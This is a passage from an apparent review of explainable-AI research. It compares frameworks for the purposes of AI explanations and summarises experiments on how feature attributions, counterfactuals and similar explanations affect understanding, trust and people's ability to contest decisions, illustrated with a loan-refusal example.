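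All three kinds belong under understandability, but they differ in what each person can change. This supports the idea that people need to understand the point at which they can act. Dividing people this way has an odd result for the refused applicant, though. Zhou and Danks hold that affected people can't change the wider organization around a system without substantial effort, so their scheme gives these people information about inputs only. But an appeal is an attempt to change how that organization treats one person. To make one, she would also need to know who handles complaints and what rules they follow, neither of which is an input to the formula. Zhou and Danks don't claim that their scheme is complete, and they would add another kind of intelligibility for a group with different goals.

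*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) likewise sorts explanations by the interventions they target. It warns that people who win explanations for contested decisions will have a "pyrrhic victory" if nobody has criteria for judging those explanations. It also asks why we want an explanation "rather than something else" to reach a goal. For example, a copy of her file would help the applicant whose debt was recorded wrongly more than most explanations of the formula would.

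#### Ends and the means to them

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) draws on means-end epistemology, which holds that a person ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers her epistemic end, such as holding only true beliefs. An explanation serves an epistemic end because it changes what someone believes or understands. Before choosing an explanation method, or instrument, one has to specify what to explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal).

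For the refused applicant, the topic might be her score and the goal might be to check the lender's data. The right instrument is then a list of the recorded inputs. If her goal is to plan for next year, the lender should tell her the income or debt at which it would have approved her. Several instruments may further the same goal. One instrument may also further several goals. For example, "You would have been approved with a debt of 6.25 or less" shows an applicant that the lender recorded her debt wrongly, and it gives people whose debt was recorded correctly a target. Goals may therefore fall into groups even when instruments don't, and a designer who knows only that a goal belongs under intervenability still has to specify the topic, the stakeholder and the instrument.

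Buchholz's own example shows that a person can achieve an epistemic end without getting the practical result she wants. Anne believes that a lender refused her a loan because her salary is too low, then learns that someone transposed two digits of her salary in the application. If she is rational, she gives up the false belief. She has then achieved her end of believing only what is true, but she still doesn't have the loan.

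### Five roles and the links between them

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) classifies purposes in more detail. Its literature search produced about 50 "desiderata", or things people want from AI explanations, such as acceptance and verifiability. The paper places each on three axes.

The *target* is whatever must have the desired property. It can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. Fairness, for example, is a property of the system, so a lender can't achieve it merely by redesigning its letters. The *mode of justification* is the kind of reason for wanting the property. Accuracy is justified by measurement, simplicity by its usefulness, and autonomy as an ethical commitment. Legal compliance is "meta-normative" because it regulates other requirements and can settle conflicts between them.

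The remaining axis, *functional role*, comes closest to a classification of purposes. It has five categories.

| Functional role | What it contributes | In the loan case | Relation to the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Knowledge about the system, and reasons to believe it | A supervisor learns how the formula weighs debt | Understandability |
| Action-guiding | Support for decisions and interventions | A loan officer sees which entry she may correct | Intervenability, where the system or its output can change |
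| Protective | Less harm, better management of risk | The lender catches a wrong debt before it refuses someone | Often needs both |
| Psychological | Effects on people's understanding and experience | The applicant feels that the lender has treated her seriously | Understandability only if she also grasps more |
| Normative | Moral, legal and institutional justification | The lender shows that it may lawfully use the formula | Understandability for the supervisor, and power to stop unlawful use |

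The protective and normative roles mostly fit the two groups, because they are reasons for wanting people to understand a system or be able to change it. For example, an explanation protects the applicant only if someone notices the incorrect debt and corrects it. The psychological role is an exception because it includes satisfaction and acceptance, which can increase even when nobody understands more and nothing has changed.

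The paper defends the five roles as "principled and non-arbitrary", partly because they match the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective human oversight of AI. An overseer needs knowledge (epistemic), causal power and self-control (action-guiding), and suitable intentions within the law (normative). She also works to reduce risk (protective) and can grow tired or rely too much on the machine (psychological). The match is quite good, and it shows that the roles suit overseers, but it is weaker evidence that they suit the applicant, who is not an overseer.

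One desideratum can also have several roles, depending on the situation. Trust has a psychological role when it concerns people's attitudes and a normative role when it helps to legitimize the use of a system. A system's resilience protects people when an overseer relies on it, but it has an epistemic role in an audit, where the auditor wants to know whether the system is resilient. A goal may likewise belong to different groups for different recipients, so a list that permanently assigns each goal to one group would be misleading.

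#### From a list to a graph

The paper objects to treating desiderata as independent and equally important, and connects them in a graph. An arrow from one desideratum to another means that the first must be in place before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. These are prerequisites in a loose sense, not strict logical or causal relations. To build the graph, experts work back from the final goals to what these presuppose, then assess which parts current techniques can deliver, and finally turn the missing parts into research tasks.

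One of the paper's two cases is human oversight to prevent risk. The final goals are responsibility and performance, since an overseer should be able to reject harmful inputs and correct the system's errors. To be responsible, she needs to know about the decision, control her own actions, influence the outcome and have intentions that fit her role. From these conditions the paper derives several requirements, including understandability, actionability and controllability, which depend on more basic properties of explanations, such as accessibility. Better performance depends on security and safety. These depend on a robust AI system, which in the paper's account depends on robust explanations.

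The next question is which of these requirements researchers can already define, express formally, implement and measure. The loan officer who should catch the wrong debt can serve as an example of the overseer.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the loan officer | State of the techniques, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The attributions reflect how the formula really works | Researchers can test it by altering the inputs |
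| Monitoring | She sees unusual cases as they come in | Methods for detecting anomalies and estimating uncertainty exist |
| Actionability | She learns which entry to correct | Researchers can test it with interventions defined in advance |
| Chronology | Recent causes come first, such as a debt she paid off last month | Defined and measurable, but methods rarely represent causes over time |
| Distinction | The relevant factors stand out from the irrelevant ones | Defined and measurable, but hardly implemented |
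| Understandability | She grasps what the explanation means for this case | Much discussed, but without a precise definition |

Understandability does badly in this assessment, although writers on the subject often treat it as an explanation's basic aim. The paper defines it only by saying that lay users should be able to understand the explanation, which is close to circular. The abilities described in Speith and colleagues' work, which the paper cites, would help, because an ability such as "she can tell which entry is wrong" is precise enough to test.

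The last step turns these problems into tasks. Some are technical, such as building explanation methods that represent the order of causes. Another is to combine requirements that researchers can meet separately but may find difficult to meet together. According to the paper, most of these requirements rely on attributions, whereas explanations in terms of concepts support action more naturally. In the loan case, an officer might get one screen showing that debt contributed −1.6 and another where she can edit the debt entry. Someone would have to make sure that the two screens agree after she edits it. Psychologists would also have to find out what makes an explanation effective in context, and interface designers would have to make it understandable and usable at work.

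The graphs are useful here because they allow the relation between understanding and intervention to vary from case to case. In the oversight case, the paper derives understandability and controllability together from the overseer's needs. In its other case, an audit that a system must pass before going on the market, understandability is a prerequisite for establishing every property of the system. The auditor needs explanations to find out whether the system is fair or robust, and only then can she judge whether it complies with the law. The paper also distinguishes actionability from controllability, which "intervenability" combines. An explanation is actionable if it contains usable cues for a change, and a system is controllable if people really keep control of it. An explanation can be actionable even when the system is not controllable.

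Classifying purposes in this much detail requires a lot of judgment. A few researchers in computer science and philosophy chose the classifications and arrows through discussion, and they say that other experts could reasonably draw different graphs. Nobody has yet tested whether they would. Three axes and about 50 desiderata may also be more than the designer of a single letter can use, which is perhaps the best practical reason for starting with two groups.

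### Words between the algorithm and the goal

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) object to a way of reasoning they find throughout the literature. Writers say that a model lacks some capability, such as interpretability, and that an algorithm supplies it by producing an explanation. The capability is then supposed to bring about a goal, such as trust. The paper's earlier version, *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022), calls these capabilities "ilities", and they include understandability and intervenability.

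Renftle and colleagues spell out the argument that explainability leads to trust. If a model is explainable to its users, they can justify decisions based on it, and their justification convinces other people to trust the model. But explainability isn't sufficient for trust, because the justification may not convince anyone. Nor is it necessary, because people may trust a model because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it. Terms like "explainable" also have no agreed meaning, which makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm has made a model explainable.

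They instead ask which questions an algorithm can answer. They imagine Alice, who wonders why a filter has classified an email as spam, and list seven questions she might have, such as how the filter works and what distinguishes spam from normal email. They conclude that current methods address only one, which they restate as how to turn a model into a simple function of "interpreted attributes". These are attributes that people can understand and talk about, such as whether an email contains the word "money". Answering this question may require an approximation, which replaces a complicated model with a simpler one, and a translation from the model's technical attributes into interpreted ones. Translation may be trivial, difficult or impossible, as when a filter relies on a number that correlates with no property people have a word for.

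The restriction to one question is too strict. Renftle and colleagues rule out "Why is this email classified as spam?" because a full answer would have to describe how someone built the model. But they also mention that one could read the question as a request for a counterfactual, such as the few words whose removal would get the email past the filter, and existing methods can provide that. The seven questions come from a thought experiment, not a study of users. Still, their proposal makes it easy to see when an explanation has answered the wrong question. The lender's formula is already a simple function of three interpreted attributes, so it answers their core question completely. Yet the applicant whose debt figure was wrong would still have to ask what figure the lender had used.

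The objection applies only partly to the two group names, understandability and intervenability. Understandability can be made specific if a designer states who should be able to do what. For example, if the applicant should be able to tell whether her recorded debt is correct, an experimenter can check whether the letter enables her to do so. Intervenability is even easier to make specific, since one can check whether an applicant who proves the error gets a new decision. But achieving either one doesn't guarantee that the goal will follow, since an applicant may understand a formula and rightly distrust it, or have a right of appeal and still lose.

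A simple test of these names is whether deleting one loses any information. Replacing "The letter increases understandability, which helps applicants find errors" with "The letter states the recorded debt, which helps applicants find errors" loses nothing and specifies what helps the applicants. "The letter increases intervenability" is worse, since it suggests that a letter can do what an appeals office does. The names are still usable as labels for a set of goals or tests, but when they serve as steps in an explanation of how a letter achieves something, they are the kind of word that Renftle and colleagues complain about.

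## What experiments show about understanding, trust and the ability to act

Most experiments on AI explanations involve people who make decisions with a system's help, and many measure whether those people decide better. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 such studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between options with a known right answer. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar cases.

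To combine results from different tasks, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). People who had AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions alone. Suppose loan officers judge 70% of applicants correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.52 would raise their average to 75.2%, while an effect of 0.09 would add only 0.9 points. The two estimates come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the predictions.

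Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using criteria such as whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups at random. Explanations added 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is indistinguishable from zero, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its 95% confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. In the comparison with unaided people, by contrast, the low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37).

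The effect seems to be small in most experiments, rather than an average of large gains in some and large losses in others. When Haag left out five outlying results, the other 63 varied little more than chance would produce, and their average was still only 0.10. The average effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of attributions differs significantly from zero, but the three types don't differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that attributions are best. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type of explanation, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

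Decision accuracy does not directly measure understanding or intervention. A loan officer can make better decisions by copying a good system she doesn't understand, and she may understand the lender's formula perfectly and still not know who will repay. Haag also excluded experiments in which participants had to predict a model's output, so the small effect is not evidence that explanations fail to produce understanding.

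### Knowing why and knowing what to change

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* asked 400 members of a French consumer panel to imagine that a bank's AI system had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. A quarter of them got no explanation, and another quarter saw the points system of a simple, transparent model. The rest got an explanation of a neural network's decision, either Shapley attributions or two counterfactuals, one for the size of the loan and one for its duration. Participants rated their own abilities from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each ability. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without an explanation.

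| Ability | Measure | No explanation | Transparent model | Attributions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the refusal | Self-reported (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90* | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| | Tested (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36* | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Knowing what to change | Self-reported (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84* | 4.46* | 4.86* |
| | Tested (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36* | 0.55 | 1.05* |
| Predicting other decisions | Self-reported (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02* | 4.31* | 4.36* |
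| | Tested (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22* | 0.80 | 0.56* |

Counterfactuals more than doubled scores on a test of knowing what to change, but did not significantly improve understanding. Attributions improved understanding without significantly improving those scores. It appears that either ability can improve without the other.

The test questions weaken that conclusion. The questions on understanding were about whether the installment rate and the years in employment had counted for or against the applicant, while those on what to change were about the loan's size and duration. The counterfactuals mentioned only size and duration. People who read them therefore had information about the topics of the second test but not the first, and they might have seemed to understand more with different questions.

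A score of 1.05 out of 2 is also unimpressive, because guessing between the two definite answers by coin toss would average 1. The group without an explanation did even worse, presumably because one right answer was counterintuitive. Applicants had to ask for 3,500 euros rather than 1,000 to improve their chances.

Self-reports and test results often disagreed. Attributions made people feel more able to change the outcome, but they scored hardly better than people given no explanation. Counterfactuals made people feel better at predicting other decisions but lowered their scores when they were tested. The lower score is less certain because it comes from one of 18 comparisons with the unexplained refusal, and chance could produce a difference this large in about one comparison in 50.

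Nobody in the experiment could reapply or dispute the refusal. Knowing that a shorter loan would help is knowledge about recourse, which belongs under understandability. The results therefore support distinguishing between kinds of understanding, but they provide little evidence about understanding and the power to intervene, and whether one can occur without the other.

### Predicting an output and changing it

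*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 online participants on both tasks. Each participant predicted an AI system's output for 40 cases, then tried to reverse it in another 40 by changing a single attribute. The cases were wines or mushrooms, which the system sorted into two types. Some participants saw weights, much like those in the lender's formula, some saw a decision tree, and some saw a mixture. The researchers hid the explanation in some trials to test what people remembered.

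On the wine task, participants with the tree predicted 74.8% of outputs correctly while they could see it and 63.9% from memory. They reversed the output in 26.8% of trials, compared with 43.6% for participants with weights. The 74.8% and 26.8% aren't directly comparable, because guessing between two types gives 50% and a random change has no such baseline. Participants with weights were clearly better at predicting wines only when they worked from memory, but they were much better at changing the output. On the mushroom task, people with the tree in view predicted better than those with weights (78.7% against 65.6%), but the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two groups reversed the output. A test of prediction alone would therefore be a poor guide to which explanation helps people change an output.

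One reason is that the explanations agreed with the AI system on only 90% of the cases, so a change that just crosses a threshold in the tree may fall short of the system's own threshold. In simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, but the real participants who were given trees had made smaller changes. The lender's rounded rule similarly misled an applicant who wanted to do just enough to pass.

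The simulations come from the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model, or CoXAM, which imitates a person choosing among ways of reasoning. The researchers identified these strategies by having 24 students think aloud. Someone with weights may do rough arithmetic or go by her impression of which values look high. Someone with a tree may follow its branches. CoXAM chooses the strategy with the highest value:

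Value = U − γ × T

The value of a method is U − γT, where U is the chance of success, T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is the penalty for each second. Suppose weighing up the attributes is right 74% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following the tree is right 72% of the time and takes 9. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.52 and 0.54, so a sensible person follows the tree although it is less accurate. If γ is only 0.005, the values are 0.685 and 0.675, so weighing up the attributes is better. People can therefore ignore an explanation they are able to use, because using it takes too long.

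CoXAM's accuracy closely matched that of the participants when they predicted outputs (a correlation of 0.91), and less closely when they tried to reverse them (0.72). The researchers had fitted the model to these same participants, so the match is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the accuracy of new people would be. According to the model, participants given decision trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the trials in which they tried to reverse an output. This was the least successful strategy, since a change that works in one case may not work in another.

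### Reading the bars or learning the model

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied only prediction, with 335 participants. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each attribute was, and some saw attributions, which also show the direction of each attribute's influence. Each of the two sessions had ten practice cases, followed by 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without it. Participants who had practiced with either kind of explanation predicted better than those who had seen none, even in the test cases without it. This is evidence of a boost in Franklin's sense, though only over the length of the experiment.

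People's performance is harder to interpret when they can see attributions. Attributions account for the output, so a person can often predict it by adding up the bars, without learning how the system treats any attribute. In the researchers' cognitive model, also called CoAX, this strategy best fitted every participant who saw attributions during a test, except those who seemed to guess. In simulations, more practice improved predictions made without an explanation but not those made with attributions visible, as expected if people were reading the answer off the chart. Tests that hide the explanation are therefore better evidence of understanding.

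Without the chart, CoAX assumes that people compare a new case with cases they remember. The probability of a label is its share of the total similarity:

P(refused) = similarity to remembered refusals / similarity to all remembered cases

A loan officer might remember two refused applicants with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the new one, and an approved applicant with a similarity of 0.3. She would then predict a refusal with a probability of 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. Similarity counts for less as a memory fades. When participants saw only importance scores, a strategy that ignored the explanation was the best fit for between 22% and 35% of their sessions. The researchers inferred these strategies from people's answers and did not observe their thinking. They recommend using simulated people only to form hypotheses to test with real participants.

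### What people read into an explanation

People can understand everything an explanation states and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of models that predict the risk of chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the two statements. For example, a counterfactual might state that lower glucose and a lower body mass index would have meant low risk, but that doesn't establish that these two factors are the most important.

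| Explanation | Correct on what it stated |
|---|---|
| Map of how two inputs affect the prediction | 85% |
| Importance of each input for the whole model | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself (an equation or a decision tree) | 50% |

Participants did worse on the statements that the explanations left open. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognized that they couldn't infer the answer, barely more than the third expected from guessing. The map and the importance chart, which people understood best and rated as easier, misled more of them than counterfactuals did. Someone at the lender who learns that debt is the formula's most important input overall might similarly conclude that debt was the main reason this applicant was rejected, although she lost more points for her years in work.

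People who correctly understood what an explanation stated were more confident than those who misunderstood it, but people who recognized its limits were less confident than those who overlooked them. Asking applicants how sure they are would therefore be a bad way to find the ones who have misread a letter.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. One open statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people believe that a higher body mass index is unhealthy, so participants may have answered from general knowledge rather than from the chart. The experiment also used only one statement of each type for each kind of explanation, so a different choice could change the ranking. But an applicant will also bring general knowledge to her letter, and she too may fill its gaps with guesses and believe she understands it.

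### Explanations that change decisions

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied how people used an AI system's advice when their own money depended on it. In the first of two experiments, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend 10 units to strangers, knowing ten facts about each, such as how patient or competitive they were. Lenders doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it all otherwise. Participants decided first alone, then with an AI system's predictions, and then alone again about the borrowers from the first stage. Half of them also saw attributions during the second stage.

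Participants who saw the attributions gave much more weight to patience and competitiveness, the traits that mattered most to the system, and less to its overall prediction. They also made fewer correct decisions. With the system's help, they were right 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only the predictions. When both groups went back to deciding on their own, the figures were 56.5% and 62.7%.

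Much of the damage came from participants overruling good advice. When the system predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, participants who saw attributions refused to lend in 46.5% of cases and made the right decision in 53.5%. Participants who didn't see them refused in 21.2% and were right in 78.9%. In both groups these two figures add up to about 100%, which implies that nearly every refusal was a mistake.

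A loan officer could make the same mistake. An applicant with an income of 70, one year in work and a debt of 10 scores 28 + 3 − 8 = 23, so the lender's formula approves her. Her attribution for years in work is 3 × (1 − 5) = −12. An officer who already distrusts short employment may see this figure and refuse her, which counts her short employment twice because the score of 23 already includes it.

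The attributions shown as explanations led these participants to intervene more often, and their interventions made the results worse. Both groups had the same power to ignore the system, so the attributions changed only how people used it. Counting overrides as a sign of successful oversight would therefore have favored the group that lost more money.

In the second experiment, 153 real estate professionals estimated prices per square meter for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. Bauer and colleagues asked them before and after the task how much a location, a balcony or the local share of Green voters adds to a price. Professionals who saw SHAP attributions revised these beliefs by 299 euros on average. Those who saw only the predictions revised them by 165 euros, about as much as those who received no help.

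Participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already thinks. When they were confident of a belief, they shifted it by about 45 cents for each euro of an attribution that agreed with it, but by only about 15 cents for each euro of one that contradicted it. For beliefs held with little confidence, the researchers found no significant difference.

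The professionals also applied their new beliefs to Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany that the system had never covered and whose housing market is very different. For an apartment there in a district with few Green voters, professionals who had seen attributions estimated 3,140 euros per square meter, while those who had seen only predictions estimated 5,141. For a district with many Green voters, the estimates were 6,092 and 4,600, a difference with weaker statistical support. The attributions did not make these estimates significantly more or less accurate, but they changed how people saw the Chemnitz market despite containing no information about it. A person can therefore learn correctly what drives a model's output and then apply that knowledge where it doesn't hold.

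### Felt understanding and felt trust

Many accounts of trust assume that explanations increase trust by improving understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested a version of this claim using only self-reports. Their 128 participants viewed seven charts that explained AI predictions, each once alone and once with a language model's written explanation of it. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that they understood how the predictive model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

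The texts raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points and perceived trust by 0.255 points. A mediation analysis divided the effect on trust into a part associated with perceived understanding and a remainder. Perceived trust rose by 0.682 points for each additional point of perceived understanding.

| Part of the effect on perceived trust | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Through perceived understanding | 0.351 × 0.682 | 0.239 |
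| Remainder | 0.255 − 0.239 | 0.016 |
| Total | | 0.255 |

The remainder is indistinguishable from zero, so perceived understanding statistically accounts for almost the whole gain in trust. Truss and colleagues caution that this does not establish a causal mechanism, because they varied the texts but not the understanding. A participant who liked a clear text might have rated both statements higher. At least one text also reported that the heat maps had helped factory inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%, and this track record could raise trust.

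The rating of understanding is also a weak measure because the statement was about how the model works, while four of the seven charts explained a single prediction. Someone who understood such a chart perfectly would have had limited grounds for agreeing, and an applicant who agreed after reading her own attributions might be making the kind of unsupported inference that Xuan and colleagues observed. The study is good evidence that a readable text makes people feel better informed and more trusting, but the researchers did not test whether participants understood more, or whether their trust rose only for predictions that deserved it.

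### How rarely anyone measures intervention

Reports from practice are mostly favorable, but they are self-reports too. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet only four had tested their explanations on users, and eight had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. Fifteen struggled to explain the results to end users, which is a problem of understanding. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, which is closer to a problem of intervention, because people can't use an explanation to correct a decision if they don't have it when the decision is made.

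The experiments differ in how close they come to measuring an intervention.

| Study | Self-reported | Tested | Closest to an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | Nothing pooled | Correct decisions | Overrides, visible only through final decisions |
| *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* | Understanding, knowing what to change, predicting | The same three abilities | Picking a change in a quiz |
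| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, *Rules or Weights?* | Nothing reported above | Predicting and changing outputs | Changing an input in a test interface |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues, *CoAX* | Nothing reported above | Predicting outputs | None |
| Xuan and colleagues | Confidence, ease, level of detail | Judging statements | None |
| Bauer and colleagues | Beliefs about prices | Lending decisions, price estimates | Overruling predictions with money at stake |
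| Truss and colleagues | Understanding, trust | Nothing | None |

Only Bauer and colleagues directly recorded people rejecting a system's output in decisions with consequences. The earlier experiment that let participants edit a model's concepts also measured real use of a control. Participants in both experiments made the decisions themselves. No one in the table's experiments had to persuade someone else to reverse a decision, as the refused applicant must.

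Researchers could test this by planting an error in some applicants' files and following what happens to each case. The share of wrong refusals that the lender corrects is then a product:

Corrected = share who notice the error × share of those who report it × share of reports the lender acts on

Suppose half of wrongly refused applicants notice the error, 40% of those report it, and the lender acts on 90% of the reports. The lender then corrects 18% of the wrong refusals. A clearer letter that helped 80% of these applicants notice the error would raise this to about 29%. But if the lender acted on only 10% of reports, it would correct only about 3% of wrong refusals, even with the clearer letter. Applicants would score equally well on a test of how well they understood the letter in both cases.
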